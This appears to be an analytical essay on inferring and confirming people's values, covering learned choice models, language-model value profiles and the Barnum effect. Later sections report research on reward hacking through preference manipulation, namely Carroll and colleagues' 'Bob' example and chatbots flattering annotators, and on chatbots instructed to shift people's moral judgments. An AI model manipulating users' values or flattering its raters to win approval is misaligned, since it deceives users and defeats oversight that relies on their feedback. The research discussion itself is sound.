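If two strangers' models agree on 73% of cases, they will agree on all of five random examples about a fifth of the time. A user who checks a handful of example decisions could therefore easily approve the wrong person's model. Showing users the cases where two models disagree, as Lee and colleagues do, is a better test.

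### Noise, fatigue or a change of mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests some gradual change as well as noise, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

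The researchers divided people by how consistent their answers and their fitted models were. The 196 people with the more consistent answers tended to rely more and more on their most important factor as the sessions went on. They may have gotten tired and started taking a shortcut, in which case their early answers represent them better. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making the choices, in which case their later answers do. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show which happened, and that researchers need people's reasons as well.

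For the 153 people whose answers and models were both less stable, the learned models' error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 people who were stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect account of someone's values can't predict every answer if that person would answer differently tomorrow.

A faithful model may also seem too simple to a consistent person. Among participants who finished all five sessions and rated how much each factor had influenced them, those who answered more consistently gave ratings that differed more from their fitted weights. Keswani and colleagues think this is because these participants named factors that hardly affected their choices. Such a person might object that a model with only two important factors had left out the rest.

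### What a list of weights leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Half used cutoffs or otherwise transformed the numbers they saw. One participant treated patients with one child the same as patients with two, reasoning that losing a parent would cause enormous suffering in either case. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the other differences between the patients were small.

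A weighted sum can't represent these rules exactly. Suppose that, for someone making these decisions, having any children adds one point to a patient's claim and further children add nothing. A patient with one child and a patient with two children each lead a childless patient by one point, and there is no gap between the two parents. The straight line that best fits these three gaps, by the usual least-squares measure, gives half a point per child:

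| Patients compared | Gap under the person's rule | Gap under the fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| One child and none | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two children and none | 1 | 1 |
| Two children and one | 0 | 0.5 |

The fitted weight gives the correct difference in value between two children and none, but it assigns too little value to the first child and some value to the second, to which this person gave none. A model with this weight could still predict many choices correctly, because other factors often decide them.

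The interviewers concluded that linear models miss important parts of how people make moral decisions, but participants never saw a model fitted to their own choices, so they weren't rejecting one. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that adding up weighted factors was closest to their own, but they couldn't give exact weights. So a person might accept a weight like "half a point per child" simply because weighing factors sounds like what they do.

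Four of the 20 people also changed their minds during the interviews about whether a factor mattered. One first said that a patient's ability to work should be irrelevant, but then began using it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. When people discussed the five strategies, many confused describing their own strategy with recommending a policy. The interviewers call this a limitation of their method, and it would also be a problem for a confirmation step that didn't distinguish recognizing a strategy as one's own from endorsing it.

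One participant worried that an AI wouldn't share "my thought process" and might therefore have different priorities. Correct predictions alone may not reassure someone with this concern.

### The same ratings with a different label

In choice blindness experiments, researchers tell people that they chose an option they had rejected. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) sometimes did the reverse, telling people that an algorithm had made decisions that were actually their own.

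In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge describes the nine experiments, in which participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, for example on a driver's skill or on how likely they would be to rent a listing. They saw relevant details, such as star ratings, and details that shouldn't have mattered, which could include a photograph showing a driver's age, gender and attractiveness, or a name suggesting that a host was Black or white.

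Participants then saw a summary either of their own ratings or of ratings by an algorithm trained on theirs. The researchers told them about the possible bias and asked how much it had influenced those ratings. People saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own. This was true with real algorithms, and also when the ratings labeled as the algorithm's were secretly the participant's own.

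The second version matters because a real algorithm can be more biased than the people it learned from. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes an experiment in which an algorithm that ranked movie reviews showed more detectable bias than the responses it learned from. The ranking itself could cause this. If people pick reviewers from their own group 55% of the time when two reviews are equally good, an algorithm that always puts the likelier pick first will favor that group in every such case. People would then be right to see more bias in the algorithm. But when Celiktutan and colleagues changed only the label, the decisions attributed to the algorithm contained no extra bias.

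Participants still saw more bias under the algorithm label when the researchers offered a cash bonus for matching the judgment of another participant who had seen the same decisions. The bonus gave people a reason to assess their ratings as an outsider would, although it rewarded agreement rather than accuracy.

People mainly seem to have been more lenient toward decisions they thought were their own. A general distrust of algorithms doesn't explain the result well, because they saw as much bias in other participants' decisions as in an algorithm trained on their own decisions.

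People did not show this leniency when they judged the influence of a relevant attribute, such as star ratings. They saw about as much of it in their own decisions as in the algorithm's. This suggests that the algorithm label did not simply make every pattern easier to notice, because people would then have seen more influence of star ratings in the algorithm's decisions too.

According to Morewedge, people use different evidence to judge themselves and others. To judge their own decisions, they search their memories for biased thoughts. If they don't remember thinking about race, they conclude that it had no influence. They can't search an algorithm's memory, so they look at the pattern in its decisions. A second explanation is that finding racial bias in an algorithm is less threatening than finding it in oneself. Both explanations fit the results for star ratings, because people can remember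 using those and have no reason to be ashamed of it. The label also made the most difference for people most prone to seeing less bias in themselves than in others.

In the last experiment, everyone saw their own ratings, labeled either as theirs or as an algorithm's, and could correct them. People were more likely to correct the ratings when they were labeled as an algorithm's, and the resulting ratings were less biased.

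A person might make the same correction because they think the algorithm distorted fair ratings or because they want to drop a habit of their own. The objections to the charity's learned models were ambiguous in the same way. Morewedge notes that people often blame the algorithm for a bias it learned from them.

### Choosing a model and disowning part of it

People could therefore choose a learned model as their representative and still reject a pattern in it. In 2023, Morewedge, Sendhil Mullainathan and other researchers argued that such a pattern can come from psychological biases. Algorithms learn people's preferences by observing their behavior, they argued, and so get those preferences wrong when biases lead people to depart from their normative preferences, roughly what they would want on reflection.

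The food charity's past decisions show how this could happen. Lee and colleagues attribute the uneven distribution partly to memory, because dispatchers tended to pick groups they had recently sent food to. A model fitted to those records could have learned to favor familiar groups. The dispatchers might have recognized the pattern, but the charity was trying to change it.

The comparisons in the study, by contrast, left out the names of real groups and showed when each group had last received a donation. Lee and colleagues used the algorithm that combined everyone's models to reallocate 1,760 past donations in a simulation. On the Gini index of inequality, where 0 means every group gets the same number of donations and 100 means one group gets them all, the dispatchers' decisions had scored 68 and the algorithm's scored 42. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas without hurting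 efficiency. Memory can't account for the whole difference, since the algorithm also reflected the views of volunteers, donors and recipients, and the simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers had faced.

Someone who chooses between two complete models is judging which is better overall. Suppose a volunteer agrees with a learned model's weights on distance and poverty but objects to the extra weight it gives large pantries. The volunteer might still choose it over a handwritten rule that got distance badly wrong. If the system recorded only this choice, it would count the extra weight on large pantries as approved too.

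Removing the unwanted weight could also make the model's predictions worse. If the volunteer does favor large pantries, a model that includes this habit will predict more of their choices than one that leaves it out. A designer who picks the most accurate model would then keep the weight the volunteer wants removed. The same conflict can arise over a whole model, as it did when the shelter director preferred the less accurate one.

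Morewedge and his coauthors' account doesn't settle which patterns are biases. Few people would defend letting a host's race affect a rating. It is less clear whether the staff member's focus on travel time is a bias. It could be a habit formed by years of arranging deliveries, or a sound judgment about how far volunteers will drive. She could have replaced it with a rule that put need first, but she kept it. An outsider who treated her learned model as biased would have to explain why her calmer, more idealistic answers deserved more authority than her considered decision to keep the focus on travel time.

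People may also reject a pattern because it looks bad, whether or not they want to change. They give up little by correcting a summary of their past ratings. It would be better evidence of endorsement if they rated new hosts more fairly afterward, or kept the correction when it meant losing a listing they liked.

Suppose Ruth often skips flats whose landlords have foreign-sounding names, and the app's model has learned this correctly. If the app shows her "You avoid these landlords", she may remember no such thought and report an error. If it shows her "Our model ranks these landlords lower", she is more likely to see the pattern and ask to have it removed.

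## Judging value profiles that language models infer from conversations

The volunteers at the food charity could check a model of themselves against the comparisons they had answered. Language models can now infer values from material produced for other purposes, such as chats, emails and screenshots, and they often describe those values in sentences. A sentence like "you value your independence" doesn't give the value a weight or come with a list of choices to check it against. Most people would agree with it, so one person's agreement is poor evidence that the model has inferred that person's values correctly.

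### Statements that fit everyone

The classic demonstration of this problem is Forer's (1949) *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. Forer gave 39 students in a psychology class a questionnaire about things like their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

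On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements (78%) as true of themselves. They rated the sketch 4.3 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Psychologists now use the term "Barnum effect" for this tendency to accept generic descriptions as personal.

The students may have been right about themselves. Forer argued that nearly everyone has nearly every trait to some degree, and that people differ in how strong each trait is compared with their other traits and with other people's. Ruth would accept "you want a comfortable home but keep an eye on the rent", but so would almost anyone looking for a flat. A figure of $50 for ten minutes is much easier to get wrong, so her agreement with it would be more informative.

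Asking for an overall rating makes the problem worse. The students also rated the questionnaire that had supposedly produced the sketch, and their ratings were not significantly related to how many of the statements they had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but rated the questionnaire 4.

People don't seem to judge a description more carefully when they think an AI produced it. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play an investment game and then read made-up predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. In the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who received positive predictions, the AI's predictions scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity, and astrology's scored 0.7 points lower. Negative predictions scored 1.2 points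 lower than positive ones, so people may accept a profile partly because it flatters them. Participants in the New York experiment may have accepted being called open-minded for the same reason.

### Statements inferred from email and screenshots

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a record of someone's computer use into written statements about them. In one test, 18 people ran it on their last 200 emails and marked 76% of a sample of the statements as correct. In another, five people let it process their screens for five days and marked 79% as correct.

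Forer's students accepted 78% of statements that had nothing to do with them, so a figure like 76% means little by itself. The two percentages are close only by coincidence, since the people and the statements were different. The 76% also counts general and specific statements equally. Some of the system's statements were general enough to fit in Forer's sketch, such as that a participant "values their privacy" or knows that investing is risky. Others were specific, such as that a participant was annoyed by notifications from the website Academia.edu.

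Shaikh and colleagues recognized that obvious statements are easy to get right, so they also had people rank the full system's output against that of two simpler versions. All three were about equally accurate, at 73% to 76%, but the full system won 62% of its comparisons, while the others won 46% and 42%. People could tell better statements from worse ones even when they would have marked both correct. However, all three versions had processed the participant's own email, so the comparison doesn't show how often people accept a false profile. The researchers could have tested this by mixing in statements about other participants, with the names removed.

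The system also gave each statement a confidence score. Participants judged every statement with the top score correct. The usual measure of such scores, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), so lower is better. On email, the system scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.18 it would have scored by giving every statement the same confidence of 76%. In the screen study, it scored 0.28, much worse than the 0.17 it would have scored with a constant 79%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, so the confidence scores may still have put the statements in roughly the right order, but an app couldn't treat them as the chance that a user would agree.

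### Two charts of the same person

Researchers can compare an inferred profile with a person's questionnaire answers. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people, with an average age of 23, chat with a bot named Day. The researchers had instructed it to behave like a good friend, with no mention of values. Participants typically had eight or nine sessions over about three and a half weeks, talking about things like work, food and games.

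They also completed a 57-question survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. Each question describes what is important to someone, and people rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. A language model then read each participant's chats and answered the same 57 questions on their behalf. In an interview, participants saw a chart of their own answers and a chart of the model's, without labels, and picked the one that represented their values better.

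Fifteen participants picked the survey chart and five picked the inferred one. If the charts had been equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Several of the five had reasons to distrust their survey answers. One had misread some questions, and another said that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale. A participant who preferred the survey chart said she had shown Day only small parts of herself.

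Like the people who chose between two models for the food charity, these participants couldn't reject both profiles, and none of them saw a stranger's profile. In two earlier rounds, participants had compared each chart with its inverse, in which a value that scored two points above the person's average scored two points below it. An inverted chart is easy to spot as fake. For example, someone who cares a lot about close friends and little about owning expensive things would see those priorities reversed, and very few people have the reversed priorities. A stranger's chart would probably look much more familiar.

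The model's ratings exactly matched the participants' own 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6 would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. But people tend to answer some questions alike, and if nearly everyone rates a value at 5, a model can beat chance by guessing 5 without knowing anything about the person.

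Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what one would get by pairing the two sets of ratings at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than random pairing, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Value | Ratings within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Forming one's own opinions | 75% | 0.01 |
| Being reliable for friends and family | 79% | 0.24 |
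| Ambition and success | 79% | 0.41 |
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |

The model's ratings of how much participants valued forming their own opinions were usually close, but they distinguished between participants no better than shuffled ratings would have. Its humility ratings were close less often but better at identifying who was humble. Kappa averages about 0.25 across all 19 values. So the inferred profiles contained personal information, but much less than the 63.6% figure suggests.

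By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. They were judging the tool, and Forer's students also rated his personality test too highly.

### Answers in the person's voice

Yun and colleagues included a better control in another part of the interview. Participants wrote three questions they would ask to decide whether someone could be a friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" Language models answered these questions, and two more about wealth and community, as if they were the participant. For each question, participants saw four unlabeled answers and rated from 1 to 6 how much each was like them.

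The published percentages are these ratings rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 6 becomes 100%. A score of 77% therefore doesn't mean people accepted 77% of the answers.

| What the model used to write the answer | Average rating (1–6) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| The person's chats with Day | 4.9 | 77% |
| The person's survey scores | 4.7 | 73% |
| Random survey scores | 3.5 | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's apparent views | 2.7 | 35% |

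The random version is a false profile, and people gave it a middling score of 51%. Some said it was nice, or general enough to fit any kind of value, as one would expect from the Barnum effect. Without this control, a reader might take a score of 51% as a sign that the model had half understood people. It is instead the baseline for the chat-based answers, which scored 26 percentage points higher.

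Some of that lead probably has nothing to do with values. The chat-based answers could mention a participant's fear of heights or copy their texting style, and the researchers deliberately asked for a single rating of both what the answer expressed and how it sounded. The two versions that used only survey scores make a fairer comparison. Neither had any biographical details, so they differed mainly in whose values the scores represented, and people preferred the version based on their own scores by 22 points.

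This is good evidence that people can recognize their own values in an answer to a new question. But those values came from a survey the participants had filled in, and were not inferred from their chats. To test inferred values the same way, researchers could give a model only the 19 scores inferred from someone's chats and compare its answers with ones written from a stranger's inferred scores. A stranger's scores would make a harder test than random ones, because real people share many priorities.

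The answers written to oppose a person's views are the weakest control because participants often recognized them immediately. But one participant gave the top rating to both the chat-based answer and the opposing one, explaining that they didn't contradict each other. A short answer about wealth or love can express one of a person's values without showing how they would weigh it against another.

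### When a model treats silence as evidence

After choosing between the charts, participants could read the model's reasons for each of its 57 ratings. A doctoral student had given 5 out of 6 ("like me") to a survey question describing someone who thinks it important that their country is secure and stable. The model gave it 2 ("not like me") because he had never brought up the subject with Day. Its written explanation, in the first person, was that this was "not really something I think about". After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it," and seemed to give up his own answer.

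Yun and colleagues consider this a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. He may also have realized that he gave his original 5 by reflex. But he had only confirmed something about what he pays attention to, and people can value things they seldom think about, such as clean water. Ruth might never mention safety to a flat-hunting app because she only looks at flats on safe streets.

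His silence was weak evidence in any case. Suppose that half of all users care about national security, and that 10% of these would mention it during a few weeks of small talk, while 2% of the rest would. A user's silence would then lower the chance that they care from 50% to about 48%. This participant had also sent Day only 70 messages, the fewest of anyone in the study.

For another participant, the model gave the same question a 5, which matched his own answer, although he hadn't discussed national security either. It inferred this from his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it hadn't chosen a 6. An inference about an undiscussed topic can be reasonable if some positive evidence supports it.

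A simple precaution is to let the model leave a rating blank. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a system that rates how strongly a person shows each of ten values in a conversation. The system has a separate code for "no data". In pilot tests without this code, the language model gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up.

The code can't fully make up for what happens outside the messages. One participant in the study texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important, so his messages to his father were a poor record of what mattered between them.

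### Asking people before they see the profile

Value Faces builds a separate profile for each of a person's relationships. It splits existing chat logs into conversations at gaps of more than two hours, has a language model rate each conversation, and averages the ratings, giving more weight to revealing conversations. Eighteen people contributed 79 chat logs with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups.

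Before seeing any results, participants judged up to ten statements of the form "I show more achievement toward my advisor than toward my friends". They gave 174 answers, and 71.2% of the non-neutral ones matched the direction the system had inferred. Agreement was stronger where the system had inferred a bigger difference.

The researchers put the two relationships in each statement in random order, so someone who guessed or agreed with every statement would have matched the system about half the time. The Barnum effect can't easily inflate the result, because a vague statement that sounds true in one order is likely to sound true in the other. The 71.2% therefore has a clear baseline of about 50%, unlike the 76% of email statements that people marked correct.

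Asking participants before showing them the system's output also kept that output from influencing their answers. One participant later saw that some of his profiles were "completely opposite" to what he had said. After reading the conversations behind them, he decided he couldn't dispute the system's logic. If the researchers had waited until then to ask him, his answers would have counted as evidence that the system was right.

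The statements covered only the ten largest statistically significant differences the system found. Four chat logs, the typical number, allow 60 possible comparisons, because there are six pairs of relationships to compare on each of ten values. Koo and colleagues left out smaller differences because people may not notice them in how they come across. If a participant disagreed about a small difference, nobody could tell whether the system had detected something real or was fitting noise.

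That is a sensible reason, but the 71.2% applies only to the system's most confident comparisons. Participants then explored charts showing all ten values for every relationship, so they saw many differences that the questionnaire hadn't tested, and the system was probably right about a smaller share of those.

The study also doesn't show how much of the agreement depended on knowing the individual. Most people would guess that a student shows more achievement toward an advisor than toward friends. Strangers who knew only the labels "advisor" and "friends" might therefore match the participants' answers fairly often, much as the observers did in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, so their score would be a better baseline than 50%.

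Koo and colleagues also tested the profiles without relying on anyone's opinion. They built profiles from 70% of the conversations and used them to guess which relationship each remaining conversation came from. The guesses were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. The profiles therefore captured real differences between chats, although some of these came from the subject matter. For example, one participant scored high on achievement in a group about completing video games as fast as possible, which he attributed to what the group talked about.

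### Reading the messages behind an inference

Both studies let people see where an inference came from. In Value Faces, they could open the original conversation next to the model's ratings and a one-sentence reason for each. This led some people to revise their view of themselves. One woman was surprised that she showed so much self-direction with her boss, but when she read the messages, she realized how much freedom her boss gave her to choose her own path.

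Other people had reasons to reject an inference. The model interpreted one man's effort to finish a group project as concern for the group's welfare, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". Another rejected a low rating for universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature, because the model had taken a joke with his mother literally. In a third person's chat, language that seemed threatening and religious was an inside joke about *The Exorcist*.

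In these cases, people could compare the messages with their own memories of what they had meant, information the model didn't have. A user who sees only "you show little universalism toward your mother" can't correct the model that way.

People often rejected one explanation while still finding the overall profile plausible. That may be reasonable, because one misread joke hardly changes an average over dozens of conversations. But it resembles how Forer's students marked statements as false and still praised the questionnaire. A few errors in a handful of conversations could also mean many more in the rest. If a user opens ten random conversations and finds that the model misread three, it may have misread about 30% of them all.

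The explanations in the study with Day gave the model more opportunity to persuade participants. The model wrote its reasons in the first person, as though the participant were speaking, and sometimes in the participant's own language. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* that some participants found these reasons so convincing that they revised their self-understanding on the spot, and several noticed this happening to them.

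Some of these revisions were corrections by people who realized they had misunderstood a survey question and said they would otherwise have answered as the model had. But bad explanations can also sound fluent. The model rated one participant low on the importance of being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab. He laughed and called the link forced. He might have been slower to object to the same wrong rating if the model had cited more plausible evidence.

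Genuine messages can mislead too, if a system picks only those that support its claim. Suppose Ruth is careful with money in 30 of her 300 conversations and extravagant in another 30. An app could show her five real examples of either. She would recognize every message and might accept whichever profile the app displayed. She could judge better if it showed her the strongest examples on both sides.

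Yun and colleagues similarly suggest that systems give reasons for and against an inference, show how uncertain it is, and link to the messages behind it. Neither study tested whether such measures help. To test this, researchers would need to give people both faithful and false ratings, with and without explanations. A useful explanation would make people accept more of the faithful ratings and fewer of the false ones. If people accepted more of both, the explanation would be persuasive but wouldn't help them tell which ratings were faithful.

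People may also find it easier to judge the evidence for inferred facts than for inferred values. Shaikh and colleagues interviewed the five people who had let the system record their screens. These participants readily traced factual statements about their work to particular websites or messages, but they found it harder to say why the system had inferred that someone prioritized their advisor over other people or was unhappy with their job.

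### Accurate statements that people don't endorse

Participants had marked the statements about priorities and job satisfaction as correct, but their reactions varied. One person felt judged by such statements, while another felt "so validated" by one about stress and unread email. A third would have hidden any statements about their abilities, "even if they were true". Participants rated only whether each statement was accurate, so their ratings could not show these differences.

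The study with Day had a similar limitation. Participants were told to answer as they were, not as they would like to be, although each question was about what is important to a person. One participant rated caring for nature at 5, and the model gave it 2. She thought the low rating was fair because she cared about nature but did little to protect it. Both ratings could be right, since hers described what she valued and the model's came closer to describing what she did. A system that replaced her 5 with the 2 because she had called it fair would lose a value she still endorsed.

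The doctoral student who abandoned his answer about national security suggested that survey answers can be inaccurate because people want to feel better about themselves. He thought the model's inference might reflect what he really believed rather than what he wanted. That would be an improvement for a system that only has to predict his behavior, but a system meant to help him live by his values would need to represent what he believes and what he wants separately.

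Value Faces describes the values people show in a relationship, and its designers don't treat any of the profiles as the authentic one. One participant's profile showed him becoming more benevolent toward a close friend over time. He associated this with the friendship becoming more formal, because teasing and bluntness had been signs of their closeness. He said the friendship "would be better if we were less benevolent towards each other". An assistant that drafted his messages from the latest profile would make them kinder and more polite, the opposite of what he wanted.

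## What a value learner can conclude from a user's confirmation

When Ruth taps yes under "ten minutes of commuting is worth $50 a month to you", the app's designers can't tell whether she checked the figure or just wanted to get to the listings. They still have to decide how much her answer should raise the probability the software assigns to that figure.

### How far a yes should raise confidence

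Suppose the designers start with a 60% chance that the profile is faithful, or odds of 3 to 2. Under Bayes's rule, a yes multiplies these odds by the share of faithful profiles that people accept, divided by the share of false ones that they accept. A no multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rejection rates. These are the results if people accept 90% of faithful profiles, with three made-up rates for false ones:

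| Share of false profiles that people accept | Chance the profile is faithful after a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 14% |
| 50% | 73% | 23% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |

When people accept half of all false profiles but seldom reject an accurate one, a rejection changes the estimate far more than a confirmation does. An app with agreeable users therefore learns most from the few who object.

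The experiments with learned models and with profiles written by language models did not measure both rates for the same kind of profile, so they don't show which row is realistic. The closest figures are for answers and rules of choice, which are simpler than profiles. On the Argentine election website, people kept about 93% of their real answers and 55% of the altered ones. At that ratio of 1.7, a confirmation would raise a probability of 60% to 72%. For rules of choice and their reversed versions, the ratio was nearly 8 in the Ohio laboratory but only 1.5 for one of those rules online. Designers would therefore need to measure the ratio with their own users and kind of profile.

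The calculation covers only whether the profile is faithful. An experimenter who changes the numbers in a profile knows that it is false, even if someone accepts it. But an experimenter can't construct a profile and know that Ruth doesn't endorse it, because that is up to her. Evidence about endorsement has to come from elsewhere, such as what she changes when the app lets her and whether she is happy with the results.

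### When the user corrects the figure

Say that Ruth's choices imply $50 with a standard error of 10, and that she moves the slider to $100, with a standard error of 20. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. (Strictly speaking, a ratio of two weights doesn't have one, so the 10 is a rough guide.) The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error:

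(50/10² + 100/20²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/20²) = 0.75 ÷ 0.0125 = 60

Ruth's choices get four times the weight of her slider. The combined estimate of $60 has a standard error of about $9, lower than that of either source alone, so the app's uncertainty would fall even though its two sources disagreed by $50.

That makes sense only if both figures measure the same quantity. If they did, random error would produce a gap of $50 or more only about one time in 40, which is already a reason to doubt that they do. After her winter on the buses, Ruth may now reject her past choices. In that case, $100 is the right figure for ranking flats, and her old clicks are no evidence against it. Those clicks may still predict her future clicks better, so the app should keep both numbers.

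The difference matters for a flat that costs $80 a month more and is ten minutes closer to work. The app would rank it below her current flat if it used $60 and above it if it used $100. If the designers couldn't tell which reading was right, it would be better to ask her than to average the two figures, because $80 would be wrong on both readings. They could ask whether the app has misread her past choices or she wants something different from now on.

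Even a clear answer may not be a good guide. Ruth could set the slider to $100 because she feels hopeful, as people do when they buy gym memberships.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people benefit when software follows the preferences they wish they had. First, 898 people saw 52 posts about news articles and rated how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models on these ratings to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles from a person's interest in the other 42.

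They then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new people, choosing it by the person's predicted actual preferences, by their predicted ideal preferences, or at random. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. For example, the models of actual preferences more often recommended an article about a paternity scandal, and the models of ideal preferences more often recommended one with tips on personal finance. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to.

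| | Recommended for actual preferences | Recommended for ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Felt better off for having read it (1–7) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A system that learned only from clicks would learn to recommend the scandal. People's later ratings are a reason to treat an edit like Ruth's as a target, not just as a noisy report of what she has done.

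However, they are a weaker reason than the table suggests. Nobody in the experiment edited a profile, and people who said they felt better off after one article may only have been restating their opinion about what kind of article is worth reading. People who got the ideal recommendation already expected to be better off before they read it. They led by 0.69 points on that question and by 0.71 on a similar question after reading, so reading the article seems to have added very little.

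The ideals were also less personal than the study's title implies. In the training data, the article the models picked for each person scored 68 out of 100 on that person's ideal ratings, while giving everyone the article with the highest average rating would have scored 65. Personal picks helped more with actual preferences, where the corresponding scores were 59 and 52. Much of the benefit might therefore come from recommending worthier articles to everyone.

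*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for applying a similar idea to AI in general. AI systems, on this view, should follow what people aspire to when they reflect, such as accuracy over flattery, because even coherent preferences can do a society great harm. Someone would have to work out what people would aspire to, and a system that gets this wrong could override a user's choices for ideals the user doesn't hold.

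### When training rewards agreement

All these calculations assume that Ruth's values don't change while the app learns about them. If developers reward the app whenever a user says yes, it can increase its reward by improving the profile or by changing the user's values. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't by itself show whether a system respects them or has shaped what they want.

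Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. They add a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how the person would judge an action, including beliefs and moods. Actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The person may therefore score the same step differently before and after θ changes, and somebody has to choose which score counts.

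In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more, and each later exposure scores +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, showing him conspiracies for n steps earns

−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

in total, which is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. From the second step on, Bob approves of everything it does, so a log of his confirmations would look excellent.

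Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, and found a flaw in each:

| What the system maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Each step's score under the person's preferences at that step | Changing the person can pay off, as it does with Bob |
| The total score under the preferences the person ends up with | The person's earlier objections count for nothing |
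| The total score under the person's initial preferences | The system may resist a change of mind |
| The score under preferences as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| Each step's score, using only behavior that leaves that natural development unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
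| The score of the next step alone | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| The score under one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick the set, and pursuing it may still push the person away from it |
| The best behavior that no version of the person would rate below having no system | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

A system that developers reward when the user says yes at the end of a session is closest to the second row. Carroll and colleagues put the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings in that row too, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can raise its score by flattering the annotators or hiding information from them.

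A system that respects Ruth's original $100 slider setting, as in the third row, would have no reason to talk her out of it, but this approach isn't always safe. Carroll and colleagues give an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man named Derek who longs to be a poet. An assistant that maximizes his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there, although he hates it once he has it. An app that held Ruth to her old setting would make the same mistake if she moved to the center because of her $100 and then resented the rent.

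The mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers could also fit a story in which the change seems to do Bob good, as when a therapist or teacher changes what a person wants. The designer has to judge which influence is legitimate, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had to assume which choices were mistakes.

These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. They also assume that the system has an accurate model of how people's preferences change, which no flat-hunting app has. But an app can influence Ruth without such a model. If versions of the app that present their profiles more persuasively get more yeses, and the company keeps the versions with the most yeses, the app will become more persuasive even if nobody intends it.

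### Moral judgments two weeks after a chat

An experiment from April 2026 suggests that chatbots can influence people enough for this to matter. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For another four acts, a different chatbot talked about things other than morality. People rated the acts again right afterward, and 47 did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

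| Average rating of immorality | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over the two weeks. The ratings moved slightly further, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that the effect lasted.

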